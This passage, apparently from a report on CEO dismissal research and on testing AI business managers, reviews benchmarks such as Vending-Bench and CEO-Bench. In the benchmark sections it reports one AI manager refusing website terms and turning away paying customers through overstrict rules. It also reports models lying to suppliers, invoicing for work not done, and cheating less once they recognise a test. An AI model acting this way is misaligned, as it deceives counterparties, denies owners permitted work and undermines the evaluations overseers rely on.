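The theory predicts that a company needing new skills will look further afield for a successor, which does not follow if the board simply made a mistake. In *CEO Turnover in a Competitive Assignment Framework*, Kuhnen and Eisfeldt (2010) studied turnovers from 1992 to 2006 and found that companies chose replacements from outside the industry more often when the CEO had been fired than when the CEO had quit or retired. These replacements also earned significantly more than the CEOs they followed. Both findings fit the theory,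 but a board that had wrongly blamed its CEO might also want someone unconnected to the previous management, and might have to pay extra to attract that person to a troubled company.

A director may know that the CEO was unlucky and still vote for dismissal, because angry shareholders can make a director's life unpleasant. *Governance and CEO Turnover* (Fisman, Khurana and colleagues, 2014) models this possibility. In the model, directors suffer in one way if they dismiss the CEO, who may be a friend or have influence over their seats, and in another if they defy the shareholders. The model therefore separates two things that the usual idea of entrenchment combines: whatever protects the CEO from the board, and whatever protects the board from shareholders.

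A board that can ignore shareholders will keep bad CEOs for too long if the shareholders judge CEOs correctly. But if shareholders mistake luck for ability, the same board can keep a good CEO through a bad year and dismiss a poor one who has been lucky. Fisman and colleagues tested this using dismissals at large American companies between 1994 and 2007. They treated a board as protected if the company had many rules that make a hostile takeover difficult. The table compares protected boards with exposed ones.

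| Outcome at companies with protected boards | If shareholders judge well | If shareholders mistake luck for ability | What the data showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results before a dismissal | Worse | Better | Better |
| Improvement after a dismissal | Larger | Larger | Larger |
| Results under CEOs who kept their jobs | Worse | Better | Better |

Protection helped most when the CEO had little power to resist, either because the CEO was new or because the board had many independent directors. But companies choose their own takeover defences, and those with strong ones may differ in other ways. Fisman and colleagues claim only that protection can improve decisions about dismissing a CEO, and they accept earlier findings that such defences are associated with worse performance overall.

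*CEO turnover performance sensitivity in private firms* reports that public companies change CEOs more often than private companies, which have no stock market investors, and react more strongly to performance. It also reports that private companies improve more after a change, after adjusting for earlier performance. Short-sighted investors appear to be one reason.

Of the four explanations, Flepp's accidental losers give the best evidence that boards make some mistakes, and the search for outsiders gives the best evidence that some dismissals in slumps are sensible. Nobody has worked out what share of dismissals each explanation accounts for. The link between industry slumps and dismissals may also be weaker than Jenter and Kanaan thought.

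### The industry effect may come from the method

Fee, Hadlock and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Models of CEO Turnover*, reran the comparison many times, varying reasonable choices about how to do it. The effect of a company's own results held in every version, but they call the evidence for an effect of industry results "both weak and fragile".

*Luck and CEO Turnover* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2015), a summary for lawyers and directors, traces the industry effect to three choices that must occur together.

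1. The researcher relies on press reports to identify dismissals. Suppose two CEOs leave quietly under identical circumstances, one in a boom and one in a slump. A reporter looking for an explanation is more likely to write that the second was pushed out. The data will then show more dismissals in slumps, even if boards behave the same way all the time.
2. The researcher uses raw share returns. A few companies triple in value or lose nearly everything in a year, often for reasons that have little to do with the CEO, and these extreme cases can dominate the estimate. Ranking companies from best to worst reduces their influence.
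3. The researcher uses certain non-linear statistical models. In these models, as Fee, Hadlock and colleagues (2015), in a draft of *Robust Models of CEO Turnover*, point out, even adding a variable unrelated to industry returns can change the estimated effect of industry returns.

Fee and colleagues recommend a broad definition of dismissal. Like Jenter and Lewellen, they found that many seemingly voluntary departures followed poor results. They add that these CEOs had poor job prospects afterwards, as one would expect if they had been fired.

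If the first criticism is right, the industry effect should disappear among departures that the press did not call dismissals. The figures in the appendix to Jenter and Kanaan's article don't settle whether it does. A company's own results clearly affected voluntary departures. The estimated effect of industry results was close to zero in one version of the analysis. In another, which allowed for differences between calendar years, it was about half as large as the effect of the company's own results. Neither estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero.

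Li and colleagues found an industry effect across all departures in their newer data, though it was weaker than among forced departures. That partly answers the complaint about press labels but doesn't address the other two. The choice of statistical model may matter a good deal. Zafirov's *Improving Inference with Machine Learning* (2022) found that methods based on regression trees, which split the data into groups and fit a separate line in each, predicted dismissals significantly better than the models in most earlier work.

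A board can be confident that trailing the industry puts a CEO's job at risk. The extra risk from being in a struggling industry could be anywhere from zero to the doubling that Jenter and Kanaan report.

### What happened after tariff cuts

Most industry slumps have tangled causes, which makes it hard to know what boards are reacting to. A large cut in import tariffs is easier to study because it lets foreign competitors sell more cheaply in one industry from a known date, and no single CEO causes it.

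*Product Market Competition Shocks, Firm Performance, and CEO Turnover* (Dasgupta, Li and Wang, 2014) compared American industries before and after major tariff cuts, using industries without a cut at the time as a control. Over the five years after a cut, the yearly chance that a company changed its CEO rose by 5 percentage points from a base of 15%. Both forced and voluntary departures became more common. The increase was concentrated in companies with low productivity and in those with weak governance, where boards had perhaps tolerated poor management as long as the company was safe.

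Dasgupta and colleagues then matched each company that had changed its CEO with one that had been equally likely to change but had kept its CEO. They compared the three years before the change with the three years after. Companies that had forced out the CEO improved relative to their matches in profit margin, return on equity and sales growth. After voluntary departures, only the improvement in return on equity was statistically significant.

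The new CEOs should not get all the credit for this improvement. A company that dismisses its CEO under foreign competition is probably also closing plants and changing products, and Dasgupta and colleagues do not claim that the dismissals caused the improvement. Still, if boards had only been looking for someone to blame, we would have little reason to expect their companies to do better than similar ones that kept their CEOs.

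The tariff study also shows why fault is sometimes the wrong test for dismissing a CEO. At the bakery chain, punishing the CEO for bad luck that the whole industry shared would only make the job riskier, because hard work cannot prevent a tariff cut. At the ferry line, a CEO who did nothing wrong may no longer be the best person for the years ahead. That is a reason to replace the CEO only if the change in the industry will last. After a single bad season, the company will need the old skills again, probably before a new CEO has settled in.

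### Newer evidence, and the missing pandemic

A CEO can also inherit good or bad conditions from a predecessor. Minutti-Meza, Nanda and Xu (2020), in *Big Shoes to Fill*, studied S&P 1500 companies from 1993 to 2017 and found that turnover was more sensitive to poor performance when the CEO had taken over a successful company. It was three times as sensitive to current results at companies in the 90th percentile of performance before the appointment as at those in the 10th. The effect faded the longer the CEO stayed. Minutti-Meza and colleagues think this is sensible, because good past results suggest that the company has valuable products, staff and systems, and a new CEO ought to do well with them. By the same reasoning, a board that corrects only for the industry may be too hard on a CEO who took over a struggling company.

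The pandemic should be a good test of whether boards punish CEOs for bad luck that hits a whole industry, since airlines lost passengers in 2020 regardless of who ran them. But the data of Minutti-Meza and colleagues end in 2017, Flepp's in 2018 and those of Li and colleagues in 2019. Figures from exechange, a company that scores each CEO departure for signs that the CEO was forced out, cover the pandemic. According to its *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025*, forced exits made up 18.7% of departures in 2017, when stock markets were unusually calm, and 36.8% in 2018. The highest share came in 2024, well after the lockdowns.

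The pandemic, the worst shared shock of those years, did not produce the record, which is mildly reassuring. That doesn't prove boards made proper allowance for it, since some may have kept a weak CEO to avoid changing leaders in an emergency. The figures are also shares of all departures, so they depend on how many CEOs chose to retire. And exechange attributes part of the 2018 jump to less tolerance of misconduct after the MeToo movement, which had nothing to do with industry conditions. A proper test would compare individual companies in hard-hit and lightly hit industries.

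### What a board can settle before the bad year

Some boards do seem to distinguish a CEO's failure from bad luck. Li and colleagues describe a study by Cornelli, Kominek and Ljungqvist of companies in Central and Eastern Europe and Central Asia that belonged largely to private equity funds. At the start of each year, the boards set targets for sales and profit, along with strategic and investment plans. The fund managers also recorded whether they thought a shortfall came from the CEO's bad decisions or from events outside the management's control. These boards did not fire CEOs for bad luck or honest mistakes, and results improved after they did dismiss a CEO. Any board can set such targets and keep such records, but an ordinary listed company might not do as well with them, because large owners with seats on the board are better informed than most shareholders.

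The first thing to settle is the list of peers. They should face the same costs and customers as the company, and there should be enough of them to average out their individual luck. One close rival is too few, as the formula at the start of this section shows. The company itself should not be in the average. It helps to fix the list before the CEO makes any big strategic move. Otherwise a CEO can look good by leading the company into an industry full of weak competitors, or escape blame for leaving a good one. (If the peers are AI managers running on the same model, they may share a fault as well as a market, and subtracting their average would hide it.)

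A board that judges a CEO against the peer group in the CEO's pay contract may be using a group chosen for another purpose. *Relative Performance Evaluation in CEO Compensation* (De Angelis and Grinstein, 2016) examined the terms of such contracts and found only limited support for the theory that companies use them to filter out noise.

The board must next decide how much to adjust for the peers' performance. If the company's return has usually moved by 1.5 points for every point in its peers' average, a 10% fall among the peers implies a 15% fall for the company. The board should record that ratio before anyone knows how the market will move, because after a bad year the CEO will want a larger allowance and angry shareholders will want a smaller one. The board should also avoid treating a result just below the peers' very differently from one just above it. If luck typically moves results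 by 4 points a year, finishing half a point behind the peers means almost nothing, though Flepp's results suggest that boards often treat it as meaningful.

The board then needs to list what would count as the CEO's own failure. For the ferry line, the board should adjust for a jump in the price of fuel, but the list should include failing to buy fuel in advance when most competitors on the same routes had done so, and losing passengers to those competitors. Flepp similarly advises boards to pay more attention to how CEOs reach their decisions. This also lets boards credit a CEO for a sound decision that turned out badly, which they can't do from the share price alone.

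When an industry has changed permanently, a CEO can pass every test on the list and still be the wrong choice for the next five years. The board therefore also has to ask whether it would appoint the same person today, given what the company now needs, and it should keep that answer separate from its verdict on the past year.

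## Comparing an AI manager with its alternatives under the same conditions

A board never finds out how a different chief executive would have done with the same company in the same year. The best it can do is relative performance evaluation, which compares the chief executive with rivals who had different staff, debts and customers. An owner whose business has an AI manager can make a much closer comparison. A model is a file of numbers, so the owner can start ten copies of the same manager with the same money, each without access to what the others did. The owner can replay a past decision by giving a candidate the stock list and unread emails from a day last March and seeing what it orders. The owner can also have two candidates run separate parts of the business for a month before one of them takes over the whole.

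A vending company could use the following method to find out whether a newer AI manager would do better than its current one.

1. Fix the task and the measure before the first run. The company decides how long a run lasts, which costs count (including the supplier's bill for the model) and what a candidate may not do, such as lie to a wholesaler.
2. Choose the candidates. They should include the present manager and something very cheap, such as a fixed rule for reordering. If the question is about the model, every candidate needs the same instructions, tools and memory. The operators of the office shop changed all of these at once and could not say what had helped.
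3. Run each candidate several times. Within a round, all candidates face the same conditions. Between rounds, the conditions change.
4. Subtract one candidate's result from the other's in each round, and average the differences.
5. Give the winner a small part of the real business, say one machine in ten, with a spending limit. The old manager keeps the rest.

Here are five invented rounds, with profits in thousands of dollars.

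| Round | Present manager | Newer manager | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 11 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 12 | 13 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| 5 | 9 | 12 | 3 |

Profits swing by several thousand dollars between rounds, because one simulated year has a hot summer and another a bankrupt wholesaler. If the two managers had been tested in unrelated years, the newer one's average lead of $2,000 would be about equal to its standard error (how far an average like this typically is from the true value), and the company would have learned little. Because they ran the same years, the company can use the last column, where the lead is more than four times its standard error.

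### Where replay breaks down

Replay requires few resources and works well for decisions that an owner can judge without knowing how other people would have reacted, such as the Stockholm café's order for 3,000 rubber gloves. The owner could give each candidate the café's records from that morning fifty times and count how often it orders gloves.

Prices are harder to compare using past records. If the café sold 60 cups of coffee that day at $4, it took $240. At a candidate's price of $5, it would have taken $275 if 55 people had still bought a cup, but only $200 if 40 had. The owner can't tell from the records how many would have, because the café offered nobody a $5 coffee. The café across the street might also have changed its own prices the next morning in response.

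Tuesday's stock, cash and complaints all follow from what the old manager did on Monday, so once a candidate makes a different decision, the later records no longer match the business it would be running, and the mismatch grows with every step. An owner therefore has to replay decisions one at a time and return the candidate to the recorded situation after each. The model's training data may also include the outcomes. For example, a model trained in 2026 that has to decide how many houses to buy in autumn 2021 may have been trained on what house prices did in 2022.

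An owner can prepare for replay by letting the current manager vary its prices at random within a narrow range. If a coin toss sets the price of coffee at $4 or $5 each morning, the $5 mornings give a fairly good estimate of how a candidate that always charges $5 would perform. They are less reliable for predicting slow reactions, because regulars may accept a $5 coffee on some days but go elsewhere if it costs $5 every day.

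A simulation avoids this problem by generating the reactions of customers, suppliers and rivals, so a candidate can make its own decisions for a whole year. However, the owner has to trust that the simulated reactions are realistic.

### A simulated vending machine and a simulated software company

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco to run for one year. The model finds suppliers online, orders from them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat, good ones can go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The machine's location costs $2 a day, and a run ends early if the model fails to pay this fee for more than ten days in a row. The score is the final bank balance, normally averaged over five runs.

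The table below combines the September leaderboard with later results. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added three models, with six runs each. The figures for Gemini 4 Carbon, in first place, and Claude Fable 5.2, in twelfth, are from a Chinese report in November, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026).

| Model | Average balance | Published range |
|---|---|---|
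| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ± $1,074 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ± $1,181 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | ± $1,338 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | – |

GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Opus 5 by $4,333, but how much an owner can conclude from this depends on what the ranges measure. If they describe how far single runs usually fall from the average, the lead is about four times its standard error, and Astra is almost certainly better at this task. If they describe the uncertainty of the average itself, the lead is less than twice its standard error, and a careful owner would pay for more runs. Either way, Opus 5 and Opus 4.7, which are $245 apart, are effectively tied.

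Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, so an owner who upgraded without testing would have lost money, at least on this machine. Fees also affect the comparison. A simulated year cost $810 in fees with Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, which cuts Astra's lead over Sol from $1,087 to $381. Sol's profit, as measured by its bank balance, includes what it gained by lying to suppliers and keeping goods it had not paid for. Even with Astra, five simulated years cost about $4,000, far less than changing a chief executive.

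The leaderboard includes no human results. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000 a year, roughly four times the best AI result. The estimate reflects what the simulation allows, and no person has earned that amount by running the machine for a year.

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) sets a broader task. The model runs a fictional software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large clients. It must infer how satisfied customers are and what they would pay from sales data, cancellations and posts on simulated social media. During the run, competitors improve, and customers' tastes and the economy change. If cash falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the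 run stops.

Chen and colleagues object that a language model plays the suppliers in Vending-Bench and may reward promises that no real supplier would believe. In their own simulation, customers follow fixed mathematical rules. This makes the simulation harder to manipulate through persuasion, though rules can also misrepresent how people behave.

Sixteen models had three runs each and were ranked by their best run. Only three models ever finished with more than their starting $1 million. Claude Fable 5's best run ended with $12.6 million and GPT-5.6 Sol's with $11.3 million, but Sol's other two runs went bankrupt around day 190. Qwen 3.7 Max never went bankrupt, but it never finished with more than $365,346 either. Sol's three runs average about $3.8 million, counting the bankruptcies as zero, so an owner of many small companies might well choose Sol. An owner of one company gets only one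 run and may prefer a manager less likely to bankrupt it.

None of the models beat a simple fixed rule, which ended with $15.8 million. The rule held prices constant, concentrated on a few groups of customers and bought computing capacity according to recent use. The comparison somewhat favors the rule, because the researchers tried many versions of it and reported the best, while the models had no practice runs. But an owner with a simulator could tune a rule in the same way. It therefore makes sense to include an inexpensive option among the candidates, because comparing two AI managers only with each other can't show whether the business needs either of them.

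Chen and colleagues also varied the harness, the program that passes information to the model and carries out its commands. When they swapped their own harness for popular ones made for software engineers, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took far fewer actions per simulated day and did worse. So the scores belong to a model in a particular set-up, and an owner who copies only the model may get a different manager. (A second benchmark has the same name. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) tests how models move resources around a company, and lists a comparison with business students or working executives among the things still to do.)

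### Fifteen real businesses in 77 hours

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published on 5 December 2026, used real businesses instead of a simulation. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 for each. The models had to think of the ideas themselves. As Faisal describes the rules, every business had a bank account, a debit card, a browser, email and a way to take payments, and no human could help run it. The models could not send unsolicited messages. They had to deliver within 24 hours, give refunds easily and sell something that a customer couldn't get just by asking a chatbot. The businesses opened on 30 November and ran for 77 hours.

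All 15 lost money.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at each business | $18, $30, $64, $81, $254 | $95, $104, $134, $177, $503 | $130, $265, $273, $303, $311 |
| Average loss | $89 | $203 | $256 |
| Sales | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| Revenue | $0 | $698 | $128 |

Astra took first place without selling anything. It spent only $65 per business on advertising. It asked for human help 21 times, partly because it would not agree to websites' terms for the businesses it ran, and it applied the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. Andon Labs said Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy", but attributed this conclusion more to pessimism than to data, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026).

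Astra was right on the chosen measure, since a candidate that left the $1,000 in the bank would have beaten all three models. But an owner wants a manager that trades, and 77 hours is too short for the measure to separate wasteful advertising from spending that wins customers who will come back. Fable's funeral programmes brought in $338, more than any other business it ran, but also made the largest loss of the fifteen.

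It's also unclear how much of the loss the models caused. All 12 sales came through Google Ads. Fable turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, and Faisal gives about 4% as typical for businesses run by people. At 4%, with sales of the same size, Fable would have taken in roughly $1,640, which is still less than the roughly $1,710 it spent. An ordinary shopkeeper with the same rules and advertising might therefore have lost money too.

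The losses leave out the cost of running the models, and including it could easily change the ranking. In September, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) described a similar trial in which seven models each had $300 and a computer for 72 hours. They earned nothing and used about $2,800 of computing, or $400 per model. That is more than the average loss of any model in Andon Labs' test, and several times the differences between those averages. The Bottleneck trial also used a poor measure of performance. The models were told to make as much money as possible, and one that invoiced strangers for $12,431 of work it had not done would have come first if a few of them had paid.

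### What five runs can establish

On average, Astra lost $113 less than Fable. Results varied so much among the five businesses under each model that the standard error of this difference is about $88, so chance could easily have produced it. Fable lost $54 less than Neon, with a standard error of $83. Only the $167 difference between Astra and Neon, with a standard error of $54, is hard to attribute to chance. Ranking Fable reliably against either model would take more than five runs per model.

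More runs would shrink those errors, but not an error that every run shares. All fifteen businesses traded in the same few days before Christmas. All three of a model's runs in CEO-Bench used the same random seed, the number from which the simulator generates chance events, so much of what happened by chance was the same in each run. If that simulated economy happened to suit a cautious manager, more runs on the same seed would keep favouring caution.

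The formula for judging a chief executive after n years can take this into account. A is again the variance of ability, here meaning how well candidates would do in the real business, and E is the variance of luck in a single run. S, which stood for the industry's shared shock in the previous section, is now the variance of an error that all runs of one candidate share. After n runs, the owner should multiply the candidate's average result (measured from the average candidate) by

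A ÷ (A + S + E/n)

With S at zero this is the earlier formula in another form. As n grows, E/n disappears and S stays where it is, so the weight never gets above A ÷ (A + S). With A at 4 and E at 16, as before, the weights are:

| Runs | No shared error | Shared error, S = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.50 |

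Suppose a candidate finishes 5 points above average over 100 runs. With no shared error, the owner should expect it to be 4.8 points better than average in the real business. With S at 4, the estimate drops to about 2.5 points, and more testing of the same kind will not improve that estimate.

On the same numbers, a board also reaches a weight of 0.50 after watching a chief executive for four years. Unlimited testing is as informative as E/S years of real results, which here is 16/4, or four years. That is a large advantage if the tests take a weekend. The advantage would be small if S were 16, because the owner would then learn only as much from unlimited testing as from one year in the job.

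Going from one run to five doubles the weight, but going from five to a hundred raises it by only about a third. After the first few runs, the owner does better to build a second test with different errors. If the errors common to all runs of one test are unrelated to those of the other, five runs on each give a weight of 0.53, which is higher than a hundred runs on either test alone would give.

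### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

A side-by-side test removes part of S. If the simulated customers are too generous, every candidate earns too much, and the excess disappears when the owner subtracts one result from another. The effects of a bad week for advertising or a high rent cancel in the same way. Suppose that of the 4 units of shared error, 3 are the same for all candidates and 1 is specific to each. Comparing two candidates removes the 3 common units, so the ceiling on the weight rises from 0.50 to 4/(4 + 1), or 0.80.

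This comparison shows the owner how the candidates rank, but not whether any of them is good enough. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on Epoch AI's own work, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

Using the same test for every candidate doesn't cancel out flaws that affect them differently. The harness in CEO-Bench might suit one company's models better than another's. A more serious problem is that a model may recognise the test, as Fable 5.2 did on Vending-Bench 2, even recalling details from the paper about it. According to 新智元, it took a supplier's bankruptcy for a set-up and complaints for exam questions. It placed small orders that earned no wholesale discount, and paid about 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs thought that caution explained only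 part of the poor score, since Fable also bargained weakly and kept poor track of things. Two or three weeks later, when given real money, the same model was the boldest spender of the three tested. The tasks differed too much to prove that the simulation had made it timid, but an owner who had relied on its twelfth place there would have expected a different kind of manager.

Other tests suggest that this kind of error differs a good deal between models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models in a situation designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. Adding the line cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. An owner comparing the two versions would see a gap of 46 points with the line and 23 without it. The experiment took a couple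 of days and changed only one line, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

Anthropic's own audits point the same way. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes its finding that awareness of being in a test shaped a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a closely related model, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic gave little indication of which way the choices moved. An owner therefore can't simply subtract a correction from the score. (Some faults never show in a test at all, and a later section takes those up.)

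The procedure ends with a trial on part of the real business, mainly to deal with this gap, because real customers do things that a simulator's author didn't think of. For example, according to Slashdot, journalists talked an earlier AI-run vending machine into giving away its entire stock.

One problem with a trial is that it may be too short. In May, PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) judged the Stockholm café on its first two weeks, but the boom was over by November. Many early customers may have come to see a café with an AI manager, and a trial that puts a new manager on one machine in ten could produce the same lift.

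The owner also has to keep the candidates from affecting each other's results. In the Arena, a version of Andon Labs' vending test, several models run machines at one location. GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530 there, against $14,428 alone. If one machine draws ten customers away from the machine beside it, the gap between their customer counts grows by twenty, but an owner with a single machine there would gain nothing, since those customers would have bought from it anyway. A trial is fairer if the machines are in different neighbourhoods, and the owner should assign managers to them at random.

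### When owners switched automated systems off

Companies withdrew automated systems after bad results long before language models could run a shop. Two cases show how much the assessment of such a system depends on what it is compared with.

In the second week of August 2007, a group of hedge funds that traded shares by computer suddenly lost a great deal of money. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo, in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007), reconstructed the week by simulating a simple strategy of the same family, which buys shares that have just done badly compared with the market and bets against those that have done well. It lost 1.2% on the Tuesday, 2.8% on the Wednesday and 2.9% on the Thursday, which were very large losses for a strategy that normally moves by a fraction of a percent. On the Friday it gained 5.9%. An owner who left it running would have finished those four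 days about 1% down, while one who switched it off on Thursday night would have lost almost 7%. Most such funds also traded with borrowed money, which multiplied the losses and made it hard to keep the strategy running.

Comparing a fund with the stock market would have suggested that its system was faulty, because the main American indices rose on the first two of those days, but comparing it with other funds of the same type would have revealed a shared shock. Khandani and Lo inferred from prices and fund returns, without seeing the trades themselves, that one large fund had to sell its holdings fast. In their explanation, the sales pushed prices against every fund with similar holdings, and some of those funds then cut back too, which made the shock worse. If thousands of shops had AI managers running on one model, and their owners all withdrew it in the same bad week, the withdrawals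 might do similar damage to the shops' suppliers.

From 2018, the American property website Zillow bought houses directly from their owners, did light repairs and resold them through a business called Zillow Offers. It relied on software to forecast each house's sale price. On 2 November 2021, Zillow announced that it would close the business and cut about 25% of its staff. It had just written down the value of its houses by $304 million in one quarter, and said that house prices were far harder to forecast than it had expected.

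Opendoor, the largest company in the same trade, bought more houses than Zillow that quarter and reported a net loss of $57 million, so this was not an industry-wide slump. A board using relative performance evaluation would have concluded, probably correctly, that something was wrong at Zillow in particular. It is less clear whether the software was to blame. The Wall Street Journal reported that Zillow had deliberately raised its offers earlier in the year to buy more houses. People chose that policy, and closing the business removed it along with the software.

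Test results for house buying also differ from business results, no matter how many tests are run. Suppose the software values half of all houses $20,000 too high and half $20,000 too low. Its average error in a test on every house in a city is zero. But owners who know what their houses are worth accept the high offers and turn down the low ones, so the company overpays by $20,000 on every house it buys.

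Then interest rates rose in 2022 and the housing market turned. Opendoor lost $928 million in the third quarter of that year, and Redfin, another competitor, closed its own house-buying business in November. A side-by-side test of the house buyers in 2021 would have correctly ranked Opendoor ahead of Zillow, but it would have given no warning of these losses. All of the companies held thousands of houses that could fall in value together, and comparing them with each other would not have revealed a weakness they shared. Zillow could not have known when rates would rise, so its timing was partly lucky. But the alternative it chose, to stop buying houses, did better over the next year than the best of its rivals.

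## Deciding when removal is worth its cost

Zillow gave up its house-buying business altogether, but most owners who are unhappy with a manager want the business to carry on under a better one. Even if they are sure that a successor would do better, the improvement still has to repay the cost of the change. The owner should remove the manager if

g × T > c

where g is the expected yearly gain from a successor, T is the number of years the gain would last, and c is the cost of the change.

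Owners can easily misjudge g, the difference between the future results they expect from the successor and from the present manager. Last year's loss counts only as far as it predicts next year's. T ends when the present manager would have left anyway, when the successor leaves, or when the business changes so much that it no longer matters which of them runs it. At the ferry line, replacing the CEO after a bad year was worth $1 million a year and cost $2 million. If that CEO had already planned to leave in 18 months, replacement would have gained only $1.5 million, and the board should have waited.

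Take an invented hotel group where a successor would add $25 million a year for six years, or $150 million in all. Severance, search fees and a few months of confusion would cost the shareholders $50 million, so they would end up $100 million ahead. But the directors like their CEO and dread the fight, and they behave as if the change cost $200 million. They keep the CEO. (Later money is worth less than money now. At 8% a year the six years of gains are worth about $116 million today, which changes neither answer.)

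The board can also wait a year and reassess. Waiting costs $25 million if the successor would be better, and saves $50 million if the CEO was only unlucky. It makes most sense when the evidence is weak and the change is hard to undo.

### Why boards dismiss so few chief executives

Outsiders can infer how costly a board thinks a dismissal would be from how bad things get before the board acts. Taylor (2010), in *Why are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, did this for large American companies, which dismissed about 2% of their CEOs a year. People often call this rate too low, but nobody had a benchmark to judge it against. Taylor built one by adding a cost of changing CEOs to the learning model described earlier, in which a board dismisses its CEO once its estimate of the CEO's ability falls below a threshold. Taylor's boards learn from the company's profit compared with its industry's and from an "additional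 signal", which covers everything else directors notice, such as market share, how the CEO spends the working day, and projects that aren't earning yet. *Family CEOs Research Brief*, which extends the model, explains that a successor's quality is again a random draw.

The threshold depends on the cost of replacing the CEO. If replacement were free, a board would act on a fairly small shortfall, but a high cost leads it to keep a mediocre CEO and dismiss only a terrible one. The model predicts how many CEOs boards will dismiss at any assumed cost, so Taylor could look for the cost that reproduced the dismissals companies had actually made. He used *Forbes* lists of CEOs between 1970 and 2006, and press reports to distinguish dismissals from other departures.

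Taylor's model matches the low firing rate only if the average board behaves as if replacing the CEO costs shareholders at least $200 million. Shareholders really do pay part of that through severance, recruiters' fees and disruption, which all reduce profits, so Taylor could roughly estimate this part from company accounts. Taylor attributes the rest to entrenchment. Directors may lose a friend or an ally, face months of unpleasant work, or care less about the share price than about keeping someone they are comfortable with.

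Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, gives much larger figures in its account of the same paper. It reports that boards behave as if a dismissal costs $1.3 billion, of which $300 million is real and $1 billion is entrenchment. The two accounts may be compatible, because the $200 million is a minimum and the dollar cost grows with the size of the company. A later paper by Alvaro Remesal puts Taylor's estimate at about 6% of a company's assets. At that rate, $1.3 billion fits a company with assets of about $22 billion, and $200 million fits one with a little over $3 billion. The split between real cost and entrenchment is more useful than either total. In the larger figures, a bit less than a quarter of the perceived cost is real.

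Without the entrenchment, the model predicts that boards would dismiss 13% of CEOs a year and that shareholder value would go up by 3%, once. (The paper's abstract speaks of eliminating the perceived cost. Taylor's own summary for lawyers makes clear that the gain comes from eliminating entrenchment, and companies would still pay the real cost.)

More than six times as many dismissals would bring a gain of only three per cent, partly because companies would have to pay for them. At $300 million per change of CEO, the average yearly cost per company would rise from $6 million to $39 million. A weak CEO can also do a good deal of damage before even a strict board has seen enough to act. And boards already dismiss the worst CEOs, so the extra dismissals would remove people who are bad but not dreadful.

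### How much of the gap is entrenchment

Taylor takes the cost of firing a CEO that would explain the firing rate, subtracts the part that shows up in profits, and calls the rest entrenchment. This means that any other reason for boards to hesitate that the model leaves out is also counted as entrenchment.

The firing rate itself may be too low. Taylor relied on press reports and stated reasons, whereas Jenter and Lewellen, who did not, put performance-induced turnover at 4.4% to 6.4% a year. If that is the right figure to match, boards are less reluctant than Taylor thought, and a smaller hidden cost would explain what they do. It would not bring the hidden cost down to zero, because 6.4% is still only half of 13%. (The two samples also cover different companies and years.)

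The gain from a successor may also fade sooner than Taylor assumed. Jenter and Lewellen suspect that a CEO's fit with the company changes often. If the hotel group's gain of $25 million a year lasted only two years, it would total $50 million, the same as the real cost, so the board could keep its CEO without favouritism.

Fortune's *Should more CEOs be fired?* (2011), a response to Taylor, points out that the board may pick a worse successor. Taylor's model allows for an unlucky choice but assumes that candidates are always available, whereas a real board may find nobody suitable that year. Nickerson (2013), in *A Structural Estimation of the Cost of Suboptimal Matching*, found that earnings drop when a company finally replaces its CEO. The same study found a considerable further cost, not shown in any accounts, from companies and managers being unable to find their best match. If we only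 count dismissals, we can't distinguish a board that keeps a poor CEO because it can't find a better one from an entrenched board.

*How Important are Dismissals in CEO Incentives?* (Remesal, 2018) uses a model, rather than press reports, to estimate which CEO departures followed from poor results. Its data cover every departure of CEOs appointed by American public companies between 1993 and 2013, and those CEOs' pay. The estimated cost of replacing a CEO is 3.4% of assets, about half of Taylor's figure. For the median company, that is $64 million. Yet the estimated dismissal rate is only 1.2% a year, far below Jenter and Lewellen's, which shows how much these numbers depend on the model.

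Remesal also compared companies by size and by the independence of their directors. If entrenchment explained the cost, replacing a CEO should be cheaper at companies with independent directors. It was about 4% cheaper at large companies with independent directors, but more expensive at small ones. Remesal suggests that small companies may lack good substitutes.

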